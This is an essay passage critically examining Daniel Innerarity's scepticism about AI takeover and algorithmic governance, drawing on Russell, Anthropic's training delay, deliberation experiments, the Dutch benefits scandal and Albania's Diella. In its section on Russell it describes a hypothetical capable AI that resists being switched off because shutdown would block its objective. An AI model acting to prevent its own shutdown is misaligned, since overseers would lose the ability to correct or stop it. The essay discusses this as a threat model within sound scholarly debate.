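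Innerarity offers no evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea with more than 10,000 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against Innerarity's view where public opinion is concerned, but the study did not measure how legislators spend their limited time.

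Innerarity does give the letter some credit as a rhetorical act that made more people aware of an urgent problem. In Esprit he repeated the view of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it was good the letter existed. Others who opposed the pause shared his priorities. El País' *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called for immediate regulation and an end to abuses by companies that had accumulated unprecedented power.

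### Capable systems with the wrong goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is one of the best-known people who fear advanced AI. Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, recalls his warning that creating a superior intelligence might be the greatest event in human history, and also the last. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the objectives engineers give machines almost always leave out something people care about. A powerful system may then push the omitted things to extremes whenever this improves its objective even slightly. For example, if a city asks for the shortest possible journey times without mentioning noise, the best plan may send lorries past a hospital all night.

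With lorries, somebody would notice and switch the system off. But a capable enough system could work out that it will not reach its objective if it is off, so it would have a reason to prevent this, even without fear or a desire for power. Russell does not assume that the machine thinks as people do, is conscious or understands what it is doing beyond being able to predict results.

Innerarity could answer that a machine that tried to resist human beings would fail for lack of common sense, because it would have to cope with unfamiliar situations. This is reasonable, but his argument would then rest on what machines are able to do, which progress can change, and no longer on their being a different kind of thing.

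The two men agree more than their conclusions suggest. A machine that pursues its objective efficiently but misses what people wanted is a good example of the AI that Innerarity calls too little intelligent, because nobody has fitted it properly into the human world. He also concedes that AI need not surpass us to cause problems we have to deal with, though he means problems that already exist. But if AI can do harm without surpassing human intelligence, proving that it cannot surpass us does not show that it is safe.

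Floridi is much more dismissive. In Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' interview *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to misinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. Some who spread it may have such motives, but that has no bearing on whether Russell's reasoning is sound. An agent that acts without understanding is also the kind of thing Russell worries about.

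### Six weeks at Anthropic

Events in 2026 tested Innerarity's claim about leading firms. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted the delay.

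So a leading firm did slow down voluntarily, at some risk to its position, and Innerarity was wrong to think that no firm had a motive to do so. But Amodei agrees with him on the larger question, and still calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The six-week delay may also have achieved very little. Lifland reports a model in which it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because research continues while the training run waits. This fits Innerarity's doubt that pauses work in practice, but Lifland concludes instead that companies should pause AI research itself as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

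In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading the details. He thinks the driver should stop.

Innerarity also compares AI to cars. In 1865, Britain's Red Flag Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Within a few decades, safer cars and better rules let people control vehicles without keeping them at walking pace. Innerarity is reassured that people also failed to set the right limits on other unknown technologies at the first attempt. But early motorists could learn from accidents because most people survived them, whereas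 Häggström's driver gets no second attempt. The only reason Innerarity gives to think that AI will always allow one is his belief that human intelligence is under less threat than people suppose, which Häggström and Russell deny.

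## Why does he think AI cannot take over political decisions?

Innerarity's case against a political takeover depends less on comparing two intelligences than on what he thinks politics is. Innerarity made it in his 2023 paper, and written out as premises and a conclusion it looks like this:

1. A decision is political if it is still unclear what to do after people have gathered the evidence, heard the experts and discussed everything they can.
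2. Such a decision is ambiguous, because people dispute the goals or even what the problem is.
3. It is also contingent, meaning that it could reasonably have gone another way.
4. Algorithms can solve only problems that somebody has already defined and translated into mathematics.
5. This limit belongs to the nature of the technology, whatever its state of development.
6. So AI cannot take over political decisions, however far it develops.

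Innerarity argues that some political questions remain open even when all the information is in, so more information cannot settle them. He disagrees here with both people who fear algorithmic governance (making public decisions using algorithms) and people who hope for it, since both groups think it only needs better data or more computing power.

The first premise makes the thesis narrower than it sounds. Calculating a pension is not political in Innerarity's sense, and neither is most of what a government office does. AI could therefore take over much of the work of government without making any decision he calls political.

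The fourth premise is the weakest. Innerarity supports it with the frame problem and the 0/1 logic of computers, which fit rule-based programs much better than trained networks. If somebody tells a current language model only that a town is unhappy with its health service, it can suggest several explanations of what is wrong, each with a goal. The suggestions may be poor, but nobody had to define the problem first. Innerarity could make the narrower claim that a machine's definition of the problem does not end the dispute among people who define it differently. That is true, but a human expert's definition doesn't end it either. The premises show that cleverness alone, whether human or artificial, cannot settle a political question.

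### What "impossible" means

Innerarity uses the phrase "epistemic impossibility" in the paper's title in a special sense. He writes that something epistemically impossible "can happen, but not because it is epistemically better". Governments could hand political decisions to AI, but he thinks this would be an "inappropriate substitution" and would lead to bad decisions and regrettable losses.

In this sense it is impossible to replace a doctor with a leaflet, although a hospital could do it and leave its patients worse off. The claim is much weaker than the title suggests, and it doesn't support his conclusion that the fear of a takeover is "manifestly exaggerated". Many people who fear a takeover are afraid that governments will give decisions to systems that handle them badly. His argument is a better answer to enthusiasts, who expect machines to govern well. He also told UOC that algorithmic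 governance is "unstoppable" and will cause problems, which is a reason to worry.

### Two clinics

An invented example shows how a decision can stay open when nobody disputes the facts. A town can pay for only one of two clinics. Clinic A scores 120 for life-years gained and 10 for equity, meaning how far it helps people who now have the worst access to care. Clinic B scores 90 and 60. The council ranks them with a formula:

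score = life-years + w × equity

The weight w is the number of life-years that one point of equity is worth. A scores 120 + 10w and B scores 90 + 60w, so they tie at w = 0.6. A wins 125 to 120 if w is 0.5, and B wins 132 to 127 if w is 0.7.

Better data could change the scores. If a new study cut A's life-years to 115, the ranking would flip at w = 0.5 instead of 0.6. But no data can determine w itself, because w expresses how much equity ought to count. Surveying residents would still leave a choice. If three residents put w at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, the average of 0.7 puts B first, while the median of 0.5 puts A first, and somebody has to decide which to use.

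The United States faced a real version of this problem with kidney transplants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says the old rules counted time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. People objected that these rules might be unfair to the elderly and might ignore medical urgency. After a 20-year process that included public consultations with everyone affected, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and patients and doctors widely praised it. The case supports Innerarity because people had to argue about what should count. Once they had, though, an algorithm could apply the result to each kidney, and his thesis gives no reason to object to that.

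The example of the clinics does not show that a council would choose w better than a machine. A machine can propose 0.7 for w and give reasons for it, as a councillor can.

### Bad decisions and unauthorised ones

Innerarity gives two arguments against letting AI make political decisions, but he does not separate them clearly. First, he argues that machines make such decisions worse than people do. Second, he argues that a democratic decision ultimately gets its legitimacy from popular authorisation rather than from its quality. He adds the second argument almost as an aside, to cover the possibility that algorithms could control the whole process.

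The second argument would hold even if the first failed, and no progress in AI can refute it. If an AI set the weights in a town's budget for ten years, the residents might agree afterwards that it chose better than their council used to. But they would never have given it the power to choose, and they could not vote it out. Similarly, someone who takes your savings without asking has no right to them, even if he invests them brilliantly.

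However, this argument is normative and no longer depends on what machines are unable to do. Innerarity describes his limit as "less normative than epistemological", meaning that it concerns knowledge more than what ought to happen, yet the normative argument best withstands progress. It also doesn't exclude AI altogether. Parliaments authorise central banks to set interest rates, and voters could authorise an AI to choose w for four years while keeping the power to overrule it. To object, Innerarity would have to rely on contingency. He thinks a political decision must remain open to challenge, and people may find it hard to challenge a number they take to be objective.

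He also knows that many voters care more about results than about authorisation. He told UOC that he had met well-educated democrats who were starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He thinks academics have to explain better why procedures matter, and politicians have to deliver more.

### Asking people what they want

Innerarity applies the argument about authorisation to what he calls the democracy of recommendations. This system would have no elections or parties, and would infer from people's digital traces which policies they "really" want, as platforms such as Amazon infer from people's behaviour what they might buy. He considers this more utopian than algorithmic governance, but suspects that some powerful people in technology dream of it.

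Innerarity objects that handing political decisions to AI misunderstands what preferences are. Recommendations respond to spontaneous purchases and may miss what a person wants in the long run, and shopping data can mislead when used for politics. For example, a smoker might buy a packet every day but vote for a higher tobacco tax in the hope of giving up. A system would probably infer from the purchases that this person opposes the tax. Innerarity gives priority to the will that people state, which he thinks a consumer's implicit will cannot replace. A better system might predict the smoker's vote correctly, but its prediction would not give anyone the authority to decide. Having to answer a question may also lead a person to reconsider and change their mind, and a record of past behaviour cannot do this for them.

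This leaves out a third possibility, in which AI helps citizens state and reconcile their views rather than deciding or guessing. The best-known attempt at this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

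Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picked the best. The participants then ranked the winning drafts, criticised the top one in writing, and ranked the revised versions.

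In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a bonus if the others preferred their statement. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In one large set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on a side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. Where members disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticism, so the machine did not simply side with the majority. But the human mediators were not professionals, and the machine cannot check facts, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement.

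The experiment is good evidence that AI can help with the ambiguous part of politics, where Innerarity expects little of it. It doesn't show a machine taking a political decision, since the participants wrote the opinions and cast the final votes. Part of it is a small democracy of recommendations, because the second model predicts how people would vote, but here the participants can reject the result.

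The designers also had to choose a voting rule, and a different one could give minorities more influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines which rule would guarantee them some influence in every possible deliberation, which is the problem of w again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the goal of deliberation.

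Later experiments suggest that it matters whether the AI asks people for their views on the topic. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions from the notes without asking again. These opinions were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those that agents wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the result is what Innerarity would predict. The agents seem to have filled gaps in their notes with what language models usually write on such subjects.

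Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that only asked questions. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy by text. Some participants first spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their groups' discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who had watched an unrelated video. The advantage over people who had reflected alone in writing was almost as large. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. One weakness is that the same language model powered the chatbot and scored the messages, though the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

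So AI can improve a discussion that people still hold themselves. If they stopped holding it, they might lose the skill. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that citizens' assemblies matter partly because they train people to deliberate. AI may also discourage people from taking part, which would be a problem for a process that draws its authority from participation. In a survey of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, although, as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out, the survey did not test what an AI produces.

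### Who failed the Dutch parents?

Innerarity's example of the harm algorithmic governance already does is the Dutch benefits case, which he described to UOC. He thinks a human would have understood what the algorithm did not, but two parliamentary inquiries describe the case rather differently.

The trouble began with the law, which had no hardship clause for extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended one in 2004. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office had to run like a machine and exceptions would get in the way. Even before a new computer system was introduced in 2011, officials were stopping payments to whole groups of parents at childcare organisations they suspected of fraud. If officials found an error, they set the allowance at zero and the parents had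 to repay everything they had received. The administrative courts accepted this until October 2019.

The risk model that used nationality came later, and it only selected applications for officials to check. From 2013, a special anti-fraud team also had payments stopped en masse, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated the individual parents. The office had a financial motive too, because it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover that amount.

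Some humans did understand. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs reported that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules, but the policy continued for another six years. The inquiry did not examine lower-ranking officials or the risk profiles, so it does not establish how much of the harm each caused. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), blamed parliament, government and the courts. It found that flawed laws had removed the distinction between mistakes and fraud, and that unsubstantiated risk scores had made the damage worse.

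The tax office had one rule as crude as anything Innerarity attributes to machines. It automatically treated parents who owed more than €3,000 as deliberate or severe debtors and refused to let them pay in manageable instalments. Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020) reports that an internal investigation found this label wrong in 96% of cases. Innerarity also says that one could at least ask a bureaucrat for an explanation, though he admits that one might not get it. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities consistently refused to explain their decisions to these parents.

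The case therefore counts against his claim that a human would have understood and acted accordingly. It fits his wider criticism of algorithmic reason much better, because ministers and officials chose to apply rules without regard to context and needed very little help from a computer to do so.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appears to have tried the takeover that Innerarity calls impossible. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella ("sun") as the member of his cabinet in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" because nobody could bribe or intimidate the system. Its appeal fits Innerarity's view that people turn to technology when ordinary politics disappoints them.

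More than a year later, there is no sign that Diella has decided a tender. When Rama presented a new procurement model in November 2026, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. The government's press service, the Media and Information Agency, writes in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement") that decision-making "will remain human". Diella is to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to. The communications professor Artan Fuga told the German broadcaster DW that the appointment was a political distraction that left the opposition "debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme.

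Checking bids against published criteria is the kind of defined problem that Innerarity considers suitable for algorithms. But Rama also wants Diella to supervise how officials write technical specifications and evaluate offers. That work requires someone to decide how much a low price should count relative to quality. If that weight is built into the software as a technical setting, Albanians may never get to argue about it.
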